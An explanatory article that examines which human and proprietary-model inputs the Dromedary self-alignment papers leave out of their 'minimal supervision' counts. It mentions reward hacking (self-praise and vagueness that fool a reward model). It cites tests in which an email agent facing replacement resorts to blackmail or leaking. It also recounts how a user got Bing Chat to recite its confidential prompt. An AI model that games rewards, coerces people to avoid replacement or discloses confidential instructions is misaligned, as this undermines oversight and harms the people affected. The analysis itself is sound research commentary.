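# Hidden human and proprietary-model supervision in "minimal supervision" alignment methods

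## What "minimal supervision" claims count and what they omit

Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next in web pages, books and code. A model with only this training is called a *base model*. Further training turns it into an assistant, which answers requests, follows instructions and declines to help with harmful ones. The method that became standard in 2022 relies on paid workers, who write sample answers and compare the model's own. This labour is expensive, and Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that open research groups could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million.

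*Self-alignment* methods try to avoid most supervision by having the model generate its own training answers, guided by a few texts that people write. One well-known paper reports a few hundred lines of human input, and another reports six worked examples and some rules. The papers compare these figures with the tens of thousands of *annotations* used to train conventional assistants. An annotation is a response, label or ranking that a person or a teacher model supplies for training. The comparison doesn't show how much human or proprietary-model input reached the finished assistant by other routes. *Hidden supervision* is input that shapes the model but is left out of the headline count.

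### From base model to assistant

A base model may well not answer a question. Lambert explains that, given "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because it is extending a pattern. In a real example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to continue. It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about an online gambling law, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had assistant training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

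A base model can still act as a rudimentary assistant, and self-alignment depends on this ability. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes how to bring this out by formatting the document as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, putting the request in the user's turn, and letting the model write the next turn.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the conventional route, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and trained the base model GPT-3 in three stages.

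Supervised fine-tuning came first. Contractors wrote good answers for a training set of about 13,000 requests, which came from OpenAI's customers and from the contractors themselves. The model still trains to predict the next word, but every document now consists of a request and a suitable answer, so the model learns to answer.

The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same request, over about 33,000 requests. Rankings of this kind are *preference data*, and they train a *reward model*, a second network that reads a request $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. For a pair in which people preferred $y_1$ to $y_0$, the usual loss is

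$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other one. After enough pairs the reward model can score answers that no person has looked at.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers some 31,000 further requests, this time without human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. They need the penalty because the reward model only approximates human preference, and a model trained hard enough against it finds answers that score well without being good (*reward hacking*).

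Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

By 2026 the leading developers use many more stages than this, and they no longer get most of their sample answers from people. Lambert reports that stronger models now write better answers than most human writers can provide at scale. Academic work finds that model-generated preference data does about as well as human preference data, though the leading laboratories still treat the human data as a competitive advantage. A low count of human annotations is therefore less remarkable than it was in 2023. However, much of the reduction comes from *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of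 another, usually stronger, model. If the stronger model was trained on human rankings, the method still relies on that earlier human work. Proponents of self-alignment say they can avoid this reliance too.

### The general recipe for self-alignment

*Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) defines self-alignment as letting a model supervise itself to reduce the need for human labels. It adds that this supervision is often based on a policy or set of principles that somebody supplied, or on a separate model that has already had safety training. The methods differ in detail but generally follow four steps.

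1. Obtain requests. The base model can invent them from a short list of seeds, or the researchers can take an existing collection. Either way the result is a *prompt pool*, a set of user requests without answers.
2. Put each request into a longer prompt. Ahead of it stand *principles*, which are written rules for how the assistant should respond, and *exemplars*, which are worked examples for the model to imitate.
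3. Collect the answers that the base model writes when it continues this prompt, and discard the poor ones.
4. Train the base model on the requests and answers, leaving out the principles and exemplars.

The standard example is Dromedary, an assistant that Sun, Shen and colleagues built from Meta's base model LLaMA-65b and described in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). In one of its exemplars, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025. In a passage of "internal thoughts", the assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and picks out the rules that apply, including one about being candid about what it does not know. It then gives an answer that follows those rules. When a new request follows several such examples, the most likely continuation is another passage of thoughts and another answer in the same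 manner.

Step four is a form of *context distillation*, which *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed as an alternative to long prompts. A prompt takes up part of the limited text a model can read at once, and the model has to process it again at every use. Training on the text of the prompt is a poor substitute. A model that has just read the numbers 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on that list learns to count but does not predict 64 in particular. Context distillation trains the model to behave without the prompt as it would have behaved with it. In the self-alignment version, $C$ is the principles and exemplars together. Step three draws an answer $y$ from the base model's distribution $p_0(y \mid C, x)$, and step four adjusts the model to make $p(y \mid x)$ larger, so $C$ still influences the training through every $y$ even though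 it is no longer in the input.

A single human-written line has unusual influence in a method like Dromedary's. In InstructGPT's first stage, one contractor's answer was one training example among thousands. Dromedary's 16 principles and five exemplars were placed before every request, and 258,878 of the resulting pairs went into training. This influence makes the method attractive, but it also makes the number of lines a weak guide to how much their writers affected the outcome.

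### The headline claims

For Dromedary, Sun and colleagues report "fewer than 300 lines of human annotations", made up of 195 seed prompts, the 16 principles and the five exemplars. The project page, IBM Research's *Dromedary*, carries the same figure. In the paper's own comparison, InstructGPT needed 77,000 annotations, and Alpaca, a chatbot distilled from OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003, needed 52,000. (The InstructGPT figure matches the sum of its three sets of requests, so it seems to include the 31,000 that carried no human label.)

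The successor, Dromedary-2, came later the same year from an overlapping team. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) started from the base model LLaMA-2-70b and added a reinforcement learning stage for which they gathered no new human rankings. The partly trained model compares two of its own answers against a written principle, and the researchers record which answer it gives the higher probability of being better. They run each comparison twice, with the order swapped, because models tend to favour an answer in a particular position. These comparisons train a reward model that also takes principles as input, so rewriting the principles changes what it rewards.

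The main claim for Dromedary-2 is that it used only six exemplars, 31 principles and no preference annotations. The last part needs qualifying, because the reward model's training also used a public collection of human preferences. LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta built from the same base model using conventional methods, used 27,540 written demonstrations and 1,418,091 human preferences. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations graded by GPT-4, Dromedary-2 scored 7.4 and LLaMA-2-Chat scored 6.9.

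Claims of this type are still appearing. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can improve its own safety "given only a Model Spec", a document that sets out how it should behave, and some high-level prompts. The same model writes the training tasks, grades the answers and learns from the grades. In tests where an email agent facing replacement could resort to blackmail, leaking or worse, its rate of misconduct fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. However, "only a Model Spec" describes what the method added to an existing assistant. The starting model, Qwen 3.6-27B, had already been through assistant training, although the paper calls it the "base model" in its experiments. The spec was also partly adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its assistant Claude. Zhang and colleagues state both facts openly.

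### Three claims in one phrase

"Minimal supervision" can mean that the authors wrote few new annotations, or that the method does not depend on an already aligned model, which is what "from scratch" means in the two Dromedary papers. A reader may also take it to mean that little human judgement shaped the result. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Counting annotations can show that the authors wrote few of them, but a "from scratch" claim also depends on where a method's inputs came from. In the Dromedary paper, Sun and colleagues point out that chatbots such as Alpaca and Vicuna learned from the outputs of OpenAI's assistants and so indirectly depend on large amounts of human supervision. They write that their own approach is independent of systems like ChatGPT and GPT-4. Checking this requires tracing every input to its origin, including inputs that nobody would call an annotation.

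Human judgement is even harder to see, because most of it leaves no data behind. While developing Dromedary-2, Sun and colleagues inspected the model's outputs and noticed three recurring problems. The model gave general advice when a concrete solution was needed, praised its own answers, and kept teaching after it had solved the problem. They wrote a rule to prevent each one. The count of human supervision includes these three rules but not the reading that led to them.

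An invented example shows that a method can use few annotations without being from scratch or requiring little human judgement. Two engineers want an assistant for gardeners. They prepare six exemplars and ten principles, run the four steps on a base model, and report these sixteen short texts as their whole supervision. To get the exemplars, they put six questions to a commercial chatbot and edited its replies. They then tried forty versions of the prompt, read a hundred answers from each, and kept the version they liked best. The claim of few annotations is true, since sixteen is the correct count. The claim that the work was from scratch is false, because the assistant's style comes from a chatbot whose makers paid for thousands of human rankings. The claim of little human judgement is also false, because the engineers alone assessed four thousand answers, none of which became training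 data. If they had written the six replies themselves and used a base model trained on no chatbot output, the work would have been from scratch, but they would still have made the four thousand assessments.

Each claim would support a different conclusion. If few annotations suffice, a small team can build an assistant cheaply, given that ChatGPT already exists. If the method works from scratch, it would also work where existing assistants are unavailable or unwelcome, which is the intended use in the Dromedary paper. The *SALMON* paper discusses future models whose work people can no longer evaluate reliably. The third claim matters most for that purpose, because a method that depends on researchers reading outputs and correcting what they dislike may not work for outputs they cannot judge.

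Input counts as hidden supervision if it carries information about how an assistant should respond. People wrote nearly all the text a language model is trained on, so no method is free of human input, but a novel or a chemistry textbook contains little information about how an assistant should phrase a refusal. Hidden supervision can enter in five places.

- The base model's training text may already contain the outputs of ChatGPT or similar assistants. A model that has read enough of them could know the expected manner before alignment begins.
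- The prompt pool carries no answers, but it shows what people want from an assistant. If users typed the requests into a commercial chatbot, the pool also reflects what they had found that chatbot useful for.
- Exemplars fix tone, length, layout and the wording of refusals all at once. Their authors may have borrowed these from an existing assistant, or arrived at them after many discarded drafts.
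- Principles can pack other people's experience of training assistants into a sentence. A rule against a particular fault presupposes that somebody has seen the fault.
- Evaluation influences a model whenever researchers use the scores to choose between versions. If the scores come from a *model judge*, a language model such as GPT-4 that grades the answers, its preferences can steer the design without a single one of its judgements entering the training data.

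## What the Dromedary papers list as their inputs

The two Dromedary papers disclose their inputs across several sections. The abstracts give the headline counts, and other inputs appear under datasets, training details or prompts, often in an appendix. The full list is much longer than a reader would expect from the abstracts.

### Dromedary

| Input | Size | Who made it | In the headline count? |
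|---|---|---|---|
| Seed tasks for inventing requests | 175 | Authors of Self-Instruct, an earlier method | Yes |
| Seeds for difficult questions | 20 | Dromedary team | Yes |
| Principles | 16 | Dromedary team | Yes |
| Exemplars | 5 | Dromedary team | Yes |
| Instructions for generating topics and questions | 2 prompts | Dromedary team, with some wording from Alpaca | No |
| Requests | 267,597 general, 99,121 difficult | Base model | No |
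| First set of answers | 258,878 after filtering | Base model, reading the principles and exemplars | No |
| Self-identification pairs | 910 | Vicuna project, modified by the Dromedary team | No |
| Self-introduction placed before requests in training | 1 prompt | Dromedary team | No |
| Prompt for longer answers | 1 prompt, over 300 words | Dromedary team | No |
| Second set of answers | 358,777 | Partly trained model, reading the prompt for longer answers | No |

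The four counted rows add up to 216 texts. Each exemplar spans many lines, which is probably why Sun and colleagues give the total as "fewer than 300 lines".

The 175 seed tasks come from Self-Instruct, a method for generating training tasks with a language model. The model is given some of the seeds and generates similar tasks. A filter removes poor or repetitive ones, the rest join the seeds in the pool, and the cycle repeats. LLaMA-65b produced 267,597 requests this way.

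Sun and colleagues wrote the other 20 seeds to obtain questions that a language model can't answer or is likely to get wrong. Each seed has a topic, a type of question and a sample question. One has the topic "Election", the type "Questions that require knowledge of future events" and a sample question about who will win the presidential election in 2028. The base model lists new topics for each type. It then receives 20 combinations of topic and type as hints and writes 20 new questions. This gave another 99,121 requests. The instructions for these steps borrow some wording from Alpaca, but that wording is only about making the questions varied and brief, and carries almost no information about how an assistant should answer them.

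Of the 258,878 pairs left after filtering, 67,250 descended from the 20 new seeds, so these short entries set the subject matter of about a quarter of the pairs. They also affected which principles the model applied. For the general requests, the model often cited the principles on reasoning, step-by-step explanation and creative writing in its internal thoughts. For the difficult questions, it relied more on the principles about reciting background knowledge and giving both sides of a controversy.

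The 910 self-identification pairs look at first like a serious omission. They come from the Vicuna project, whose chatbot learned from ChatGPT conversations, so they might contain ChatGPT's answers. A copy of the project's code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, shows that they don't. One script holds three groups of stock questions, each with its own stock answers, and pairs every question in a group with every answer:

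$$9 \times 5 + 7 \times 7 + 68 \times 12 = 910.$$

The total matches the number in the Dromedary paper, so the pairs almost certainly came from here. The first group contains questions about the assistant's name, and the second contains questions about who made it. The third has 68 versions of the question whether the assistant is ChatGPT, another OpenAI model or some other company's work, with 12 ways of saying no. The 910 pairs are therefore built from 84 questions and 24 answers, all templates with blanks for a name and an organisation. The original templates would also have made the assistant deny that IBM trained it. Several of Dromedary's creators worked at IBM, and they used a modified version. The pairs teach the model what to call itself and almost nothing about how to treat a request, so leaving them out of the count makes little difference.

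The prompt for longer answers matters more. The principles and exemplars together took up about 1,800 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so Sun and colleagues capped each answer at 256 tokens to make it fit. In tests, the model trained on these answers was often too brief, and it sometimes recited a Wikipedia passage without addressing the question. They responded with a new prompt that describes an assistant called "Dromedary (extensive)", which writes long, well-organised paragraphs and may cover historical context, scientific principles and differing perspectives. The prompt then gives a sample self-introduction that repeats several of the 16 principles almost word for word.

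The partly trained model used this prompt to answer nearly all the requests again, including about 100,000 that the first filter had dropped. Sun and colleagues then went back to the untrained LLaMA-65b and trained it on the 358,777 new answers. The final Dromedary therefore learned directly from text generated with a prompt that the headline breakdown omits. The original principles and exemplars influenced it only through the model that generated those answers.

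The prompt for longer answers raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 57% to 61% on TruthfulQA, a test built around questions that invite false answers. It also lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 85% to 83%, a kind of loss that Sun and colleagues named a "verbose tax". The prompt is clearly hidden supervision, but it is so short that adding it would hardly change the total. IBM Research's project page in effect does include it, because the prompt is in a linked folder that the page describes as holding all the human annotations.

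### Dromedary-2

For the second model, the team took prompts from existing collections instead of generating them with the base model. They also dropped the separate training stage for longer answers. LLaMA-2 has a longer context window than its predecessor, and the team added a sixth exemplar that showed a fuller answer, with an overview, details and a summary. The reinforcement learning stage used additional inputs.

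| Input | Size | Who made it | In the headline count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars | 6 | Dromedary-2 team, with one from the Vicuna project's software | Yes |
| Principles for writing answers | 17 | Dromedary-2 team | Yes |
| Principles for reinforcement learning | 14 | Dromedary-2 team | Yes |
| Principles for comparing answers | 10, each with a negated version | Dromedary-2 team | No |
| Rules against reward hacking | 3 | Dromedary-2 team | No |
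| ShareGPT requests | 90,000 | ChatGPT users | No |
| Dolly requests | 10,000 | Employees of Databricks, a software company | No |
| OpenAssistant requests | 10,000 for writing answers, 9,800 for comparing them | Volunteers | No |
| OpenOrca requests | 40,000 | Compilers of academic language tasks | No |
| MATH problems | 7,500 | Compilers of a mathematics dataset | No |
| HH-RLHF preferences | 160,000 | People comparing chatbot answers for Anthropic | No |
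| SHP preferences | 160,000 | Reddit users, through their votes | No |
| Reward bonuses for length and language | 2 formulas | Dromedary-2 team | No |

The two papers count requests differently. In the first, seed requests make up 195 of the 216 texts counted. In the second, Sun and colleagues train the assistant on 157,500 requests from outside collections and count none of them. The headline figure fell from "fewer than 300 lines" to six exemplars and 31 principles partly because the second paper left requests out of the count, even though it used far more human-written ones.

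### What a request conveys without its answer

ShareGPT was a website where people could post their conversations with ChatGPT. The Vicuna team trained their chatbot on conversations collected from it. They used about 125,000 conversations for a later version and decided not to release them, according to a copy of the project's documentation on the code-hosting site GitLink. Sun and colleagues used a reconstruction that somebody else had posted online. It supplied 90,000 of the 150,000 requests for which the base model wrote training answers.

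They removed ChatGPT's replies and kept only the user's first message from each conversation. Leaving out later messages is an important safeguard because those messages usually react to what the chatbot has just written. A user might ask for a shorter version, point out an error or thank it for the right answer. Even with the replies deleted, such messages would contain a good deal of information about ChatGPT's answers and what people thought of them.

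The first messages still influence the trained model. With $C$ for the principles and exemplars, $p_0$ for the base model and $D$ for the prompt pool, the first training stage minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0(y \mid C,\,x)}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big].$$

The base model writes every answer $y$, but $D$ determines how often each kind of request occurs, and therefore which behaviour gets the most training. A developer who had never seen people use a chatbot would have to guess how many requests should concern computer code, cover letters or homework. With ShareGPT, ChatGPT's users have already supplied those proportions. These users had also learned by trial and error what was worth asking a chatbot, so their requests reflect ChatGPT's abilities as well as their own needs.

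The pool also gives the model practice with the way real users phrase requests. They paste in documents, leave out context, and put several demands in one message. In the first Dromedary, by contrast, the prompt for difficult questions called for short, single-sentence requests.

Finally, ShareGPT contains only the conversations that people chose to share. By contrast, WildChat, a collection from the research institute Ai2, includes dull and unsuccessful exchanges too, because Ai2 gave people free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their chats recorded. ShareGPT users presumably posted mostly conversations that they found useful, impressive or funny. The presence of a request in the pool is therefore weak evidence that someone liked the answer it originally received, and the pool leans towards tasks that ChatGPT did well.

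It is unclear how much any of this affected Dromedary-2. In a side experiment, Sun and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-70b by reinforcement learning on principles about harmlessness. Its score on the harmlessness part of a multiple-choice test rose from 0.91 to 0.93, while ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-Chat both scored 0.95. They suggest that the other two models may have had more safety training, or that ShareGPT requests may have been a poor substitute for requests designed to provoke harmful answers. The second explanation is plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for it because that part of the test has only about 50 questions, so a gap of 0.02 is a single question. The first paper's record of which principles were used for each of its two pools of requests is better evidence that the choice of requests affects what a model learns.

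In the smaller collections, Databricks employees and OpenAssistant volunteers wrote their requests specifically for training assistants, so the requests reflect their ideas of what an assistant is for. OpenOrca's requests come from collections of academic language tasks reworded as instructions, so they are weaker evidence of what ordinary users want.

### Human preferences behind a count of zero

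Sun and colleagues write that all their training datasets are "prompt datasets" that come without sample answers. This is a fair description of the collections of requests as they used them, but not of HH-RLHF and SHP, which consist of pairs of answers with a label for the better one. They trained the reward model on 320,000 such pairs before training it on any comparisons made by the partly trained assistant. The paper's main table nevertheless lists zero preference annotations for Dromedary-2.

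HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") is a public Anthropic dataset in which people chatted with a language model and picked the better of two replies. Many of the replies came from models that already had some alignment training. According to the GitHub list *awesome llm human preference datasets*, the model wrote several candidate replies for about 54,000 of the comparisons, and a preference model trained on earlier human choices picked the best. The list attributes another 22,000 to a set that Anthropic updated weekly over five weeks, which includes replies from models trained by reinforcement learning on human feedback. The reward model for Dromedary-2 therefore learned from both human judgements and the outputs of a company's partly aligned assistants, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to work from scratch.

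People produced the preferences in the SHP data, although Sun and colleagues call them "synthetic preferences", a term that would normally mean a model had produced the labels. SHP stands for Stanford Human Preferences. According to the dataset's catalogue entry, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2025), *Stanford Human Preferences (SHP)*, the preferences come from up- and down-votes on Reddit. The download page, Stanford NLP's *SHP*, has a folder for each Reddit forum, including ones for questions about baking, cars and academic life. People wrote the answers as well as voting on them.

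The word "synthetic" may refer to how the dataset's creators derived the labels. No voter saw two answers side by side and chose one, so the creators inferred each preference from the scores. Scores alone would be misleading, because an early comment gets more readers and so tends to collect more votes. According to a copy of the dataset's description on DagsHub, a data-sharing site, the creators therefore also used the time of posting. When a later comment scores higher than an earlier one, greater exposure can't be the reason. The labels are inferences about human opinion drawn entirely from human behaviour, so they belong in the human column.

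Sun and colleagues tested several versions of the reward model on held-out pairs from HH-RLHF, which gives some idea of what the human preferences contributed. The table below shows how often each judge agreed with the human choice, where guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Agreement on helpfulness | Agreement on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Dromedary-2 before reinforcement learning, asked which answer is better on the quality in question | 68.4% | 54.3% |
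| Reward model after training on HH-RLHF and SHP only | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| Finished reward model, given helpfulness principles | 72.1% | 64.1% |
| Finished reward model, given harmlessness principles | 59.2% | 71.2% |

After training on human preferences alone, the reward model agreed with people almost as often as the finished version did at its best. Later training on the assistant's own comparisons raised agreement by less than one percentage point on either test, but it made the model controllable, since the finished model's verdicts change with the principles it is given. Without any human preferences, the assistant judged helpfulness fairly well but did little better than chance on harmlessness.

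The comparison favours the human data somewhat, because the test pairs come from the same collection as half of the training pairs, and prompting an assistant to judge pairs is a cruder method than training a reward model. A fairer test would train a second reward model on the assistant's comparisons alone. Even so, the figures weaken one of the paper's main conclusions, that feedback from AI can fully replace human feedback in aligning a model from scratch. Sun and colleagues call their result a "definitive confirmation" of this. They criticise earlier methods for starting from models already trained on human preferences. Dromedary-2's assistant doesn't start from such a model, but the reward model used to train it was first trained on human preferences.

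### The rules against reward hacking

The three rules against vague advice, self-praise and excessive teaching are another uncounted input. In this case, the paper measures the effect of one added sentence.

A rule of this kind works only if the reward model can apply a prohibition. To train it to do so, Sun and colleagues wrote a negated version of each of the ten principles used for comparing answers. In one of their examples, answers A and B score 2 and 1 for concision, 3 and 5 for ethics, and 6 and 5 for being specific. The principle with the largest gap, here ethics, decides the label. The reward model is therefore trained to prefer B when given the ordinary version of that principle and A when given the negated one. After many such examples, its preferences follow whatever rules it is given, including rules written after its training.

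For the test, Sun and colleagues took pairs from HH-RLHF and added a few sentences of self-praise, which described the response as helpful, accurate and safe. They evidently added the praise to the worse answer, because the reward model's agreement with the human choice, under its usual helpfulness principles, fell from 72.1% on the original pairs to 17.3% on the altered ones. With new principles, such as one telling the AI to "avoid commenting its own response", agreement was 69.8% on the original pairs and 89.8% on the altered ones. It was higher on the altered pairs because the praise now identified the worse answer.

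This reduces the need for human annotation. In conventional training, the reward model becomes unreliable as the assistant changes, so developers collect new human comparisons to repair it. Sun and colleagues, who note that Anthropic and Meta did this weekly, instead wrote three sentences for Dromedary-2 and kept the same reward model. Their approach still depends on people who can spot the faults, although they suggest in a footnote that language models might describe these faults in future.

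The headline figure of 31 principles doesn't include these three rules. It is the sum of the 17 principles for writing answers and the 14 for reinforcement learning, and neither list has a rule against any of the three faults. The figure also omits the ten principles for comparing answers, although six of them reappear among the 14 in the same or nearly the same words. Counting all four sets gives 44 texts, or 54 with the negated versions. That is still a small number, but the omission matters because the three rules are the part of the written input that most clearly records human judgement of the model's behaviour.

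Sun and colleagues also adjusted the reward with two formulas, because their assistant sometimes struggled to tell which of two answers was more helpful. The first gave a bonus for answering in the user's language, because weaker assistants sometimes replied in English to requests in other languages. The second depended on length. For general questions, it divided the answer's length by the 1,024-token maximum and added five times the result, so a 512-token answer gained 2.5. For reasoning problems, it reduced the reward for long answers. They justified the length bonus by observing that users, and assistants trained on human feedback, tend to prefer longer responses. The bonus therefore supplemented the model's own judgement with a known preference of people and other assistants, without using any annotations.

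### What the authors count

Sun and colleagues have a good answer to any charge of concealment because their own papers list every input in the two tables. The IBM Research page also links to the generated training data and the complete training code for the first stage, so they publish far more than most developers of commercial assistants.

The Dromedary papers also left a great deal of available supervision unused. All four of the main request collections came with answers, from ChatGPT, Databricks employees, volunteers and OpenAI's GPT models. Training on those answers would have been easier than making a base model write new ones. The claim that the answers came from the base model and a handful of exemplars is accurate for the supervised stage.

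The argument for the Dromedary papers' preference count is that it refers to what people produced for the project. Human comparisons of a model's own outputs are the expensive kind, since nobody can collect them before the model exists. Lambert supports the distinction, reporting that preference data from the model itself or a closely related one is more useful than public collections that pool the outputs of many models. The comparison with LLaMA-2-Chat is also fair on this basis, because its count covers only the new preferences Meta gathered, not the public collections Meta also used.

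However, the papers don't apply this rule consistently. The first counts 175 seed tasks that other researchers had written and published. The second counts reused data for some competing models. The table that includes Dromedary-2 lists 9,846 annotations for Guanaco, another chatbot, all from the public OpenAssistant collection. If the table counted reused data for Dromedary-2 too, its entry for preference annotations would be 320,000.

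## Where the principles and worked examples came from

The Dromedary count includes the 16 principles and five exemplars as texts the team wrote. Sun and colleagues say they "brainstormed" the principles, inspired by Constitutional AI (an Anthropic method for training a model with written rules), Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, and research on prompts that improve a model's performance. For Bing, they cite Microsoft's public page introducing the product, but several principles repeat sentences from the chatbot's confidential instructions, which had leaked earlier that year. The exemplars also read a lot like ChatGPT's responses.

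### The leaked Bing Chat rules

Microsoft opened Bing Chat, which ran on an OpenAI model, to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. Each conversation began with a hidden prompt that listed the model's rules and called it by the codename "Sydney". Within days, Stanford student Kevin Liu got the chatbot to recite this prompt, according to Business Insider's *The GPT-powered Bing chatbot may have just revealed its secret alias* (2023). Software developer Simon Willison posted an excerpt on 9 February, and GitHub user Coxxs (2023) posted a much fuller copy four days later.

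Microsoft confirmed that the rules were real after The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* warned that the chatbot might have invented them, as chatbots can when asked for their rules. BGR's *Bing’s secret AI rules powering its ChatGPT-like chat have been revealed* (2023) quotes Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, who called them "part of an evolving list of controls". Microsoft did not vouch for any particular copy. The copies from BGR and Coxxs have different rules on advertising, and only the Coxxs copy includes the opening line. The other sentences below are the same in both, apart from small grammar corrections in BGR's copy.

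| Dromedary's prompt | Bing Chat's prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Opening: "Consider an AI assistant whose codename is Watson" | "Consider Bing Chat whose codename is Sydney" | Names only |
| Principle 3: "positive, interesting, helpful and engaging" | "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging" | One adjective |
| Principle 5: "logics and reasoning should be rigorous, intelligent and defensible" | Same words | Name only |
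| Principle 6: "respond thoroughly and comprehensively to cover multiple aspects in depth" | Same words | Name only |
| Principle 12: knowledge "only current until some point in the year of 2021" | Same words | Name, and no closing sentence about web searches |
| Principle 15: "poems, stories, code (programs), essays, songs, celebrity parodies, summaries, translations" | "poems, stories, code, essays, songs, celebrity parodies" | Two extra items and small changes of wording |

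These matches can't be a coincidence. Principle 5 repeats Microsoft's odd plural "logics", which BGR corrected, and few people would think of celebrity parodies when listing what an assistant can write. Principles 3, 5, 6 and 15 also appear in the same order as in Microsoft's list, where all four are in one block about the chatbot's profile and general capabilities. Much of the rest of that list covers web searches, advertisements and suggested follow-up questions, which Dromedary didn't need.

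Another five principles resemble a Microsoft rule only in subject. Principle 1 discourages users from harmful topics, whereas Microsoft wanted Bing Chat to perform a similar but harmless task. Principle 2 asks for informative answers, as Microsoft did. Principle 7 has the assistant admit what it does not know, while Microsoft's nearest rule barred the chatbot from adding anything of its own when search results were incomplete. Principle 8 grounds answers in remembered Wikipedia passages, while Bing Chat cited search results. The two prompts almost conflict on controversial subjects, since principle 14 calls for extensive arguments from both sides and Microsoft wanted its chatbot to avoid being controversial.

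The remaining six principles have no counterpart. They cover judging whether a question is valid (4), having no real-time information (9), asking for clarification (10), attending to numbers (11), reasoning step by step (13) and attempting tasks that a computer could do (16). Principle 9 would have been false for Bing Chat, which could search the web. Sun and colleagues credit published research for step-by-step reasoning and for the Wikipedia recitation in principle 8.

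Microsoft's wording also appears later in the process, in the prompt for longer answers, which produced the training data for the final Dromedary. The sample self-introduction in that prompt contains close versions of principles 3, 5 and 6. A separate prompt for using the finished model in other languages lists English, Chinese, Japanese, Spanish, French and German, the same six languages in the same order as in Microsoft's rules. The language prompt played no part in training, so it adds no supervision, but it is further evidence that the team worked from the leaked text.

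### ChatGPT's manner in the exemplars

The five exemplars are about the US president in 2025, Zhiqing Sun (the paper's first author), a list of numbers to sort, the weather, and the alpaca's family. Three of the answers start with "As an AI language model", a stock ChatGPT opening at the time. The answer about the president continues "my knowledge only goes up until September 2021", the same knowledge cutoff OpenAI gave for the models behind ChatGPT.

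That date does not fit LLaMA, the model trained on these answers. According to Meta's LLaMA paper, its main web crawls date from 2017 to 2020 and its copies of Wikipedia from the summer of 2022. The exemplars therefore taught Dromedary to tell users something false about itself. They may also have taught it to deny knowing about events in early 2022 that were covered in its Wikipedia data. These sources all predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so LLaMA is unlikely to have learned ChatGPT's phrases from them.

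Dromedary got the phrase and the date from its exemplars, while Vicuna probably got them from ChatGPT, judging by a set of sample answers in the Dromedary paper. Asked about the day's weather in New York, the original LLaMA made up a forecast, including temperatures and wind speeds. Vicuna, a LLaMA model further trained on ChatGPT conversations, replied that "as an AI language model" it had no real-time information and that its data ended in 2021. This comparison uses only one answer from each model.

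The Dromedary team may have edited ChatGPT's replies or imitated its style from memory, rather than pasting the replies in unchanged. The "internal thoughts", which cite rules by number, are not in ChatGPT's style at all. The weather exemplar also contains a grammatical slip that ChatGPT would be unlikely to make. It suggests that the user "check your local weather forecast" and, as a second item, "or by watching the news". Whether the team edited or imitated the replies, it took the style from an assistant trained on human rankings.

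### How five answers shaped the rest

A base model writes an answer one token at a time. With $C$ for the principles and exemplars and $x$ for the request, the probability of an answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p_0(y \mid C, x) = \prod_{t} p_0(y_t \mid C, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

When three of the five answers in $C$ start with the same five words, the next answer is likely to start with them too. Once the model has written those words, it continues from them, which makes the rest of the pattern more likely. In the exemplars on the president and the weather, the pattern is a statement of what the assistant cannot do, then "However, I can", then a numbered list. After training on many such answers, the model follows the pattern even without the exemplars.

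Sun and colleagues print 16 hand-picked answers, one for each principle, from the stage in which the model still had the exemplars in its prompt. Six of them contain "As an AI language model" or a close variant. Seven begin with "Sure!", as the exemplar on sorting numbers does. When asked for characters from the 2023 season of *Stranger Things*, the model repeated nearly the whole answer about the president, including the date September 2021. When asked for directions to a mall, it reproduced the grammatical slip, with advice to check a map "or by asking a local resident or tour guide".

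The phrases persist after training, when the exemplars are no longer in the prompt. The paper shows Dromedary's answers to eight harmful or sensitive questions from earlier research. Seven start with "As an AI language model", go on to "However, I can" and end in a numbered list. None of the other models' answers to those questions contains the opening phrase. The team's prompts for the trained model introduce it as "an AI language model", which may have encouraged the opening, but they do not contain the rest of the pattern.

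None of the exemplars contains a harmful request, but they still shaped Dromedary's refusals, which take their form from exemplar answers about things the model could not know. For example, when a user wanted to steal from a grocery store, Dromedary replied that it was "unable to provide any information", as if it lacked the knowledge. Principle 1 probably contributed the disapproval that follows, but the layout and much of the wording come from the exemplars.

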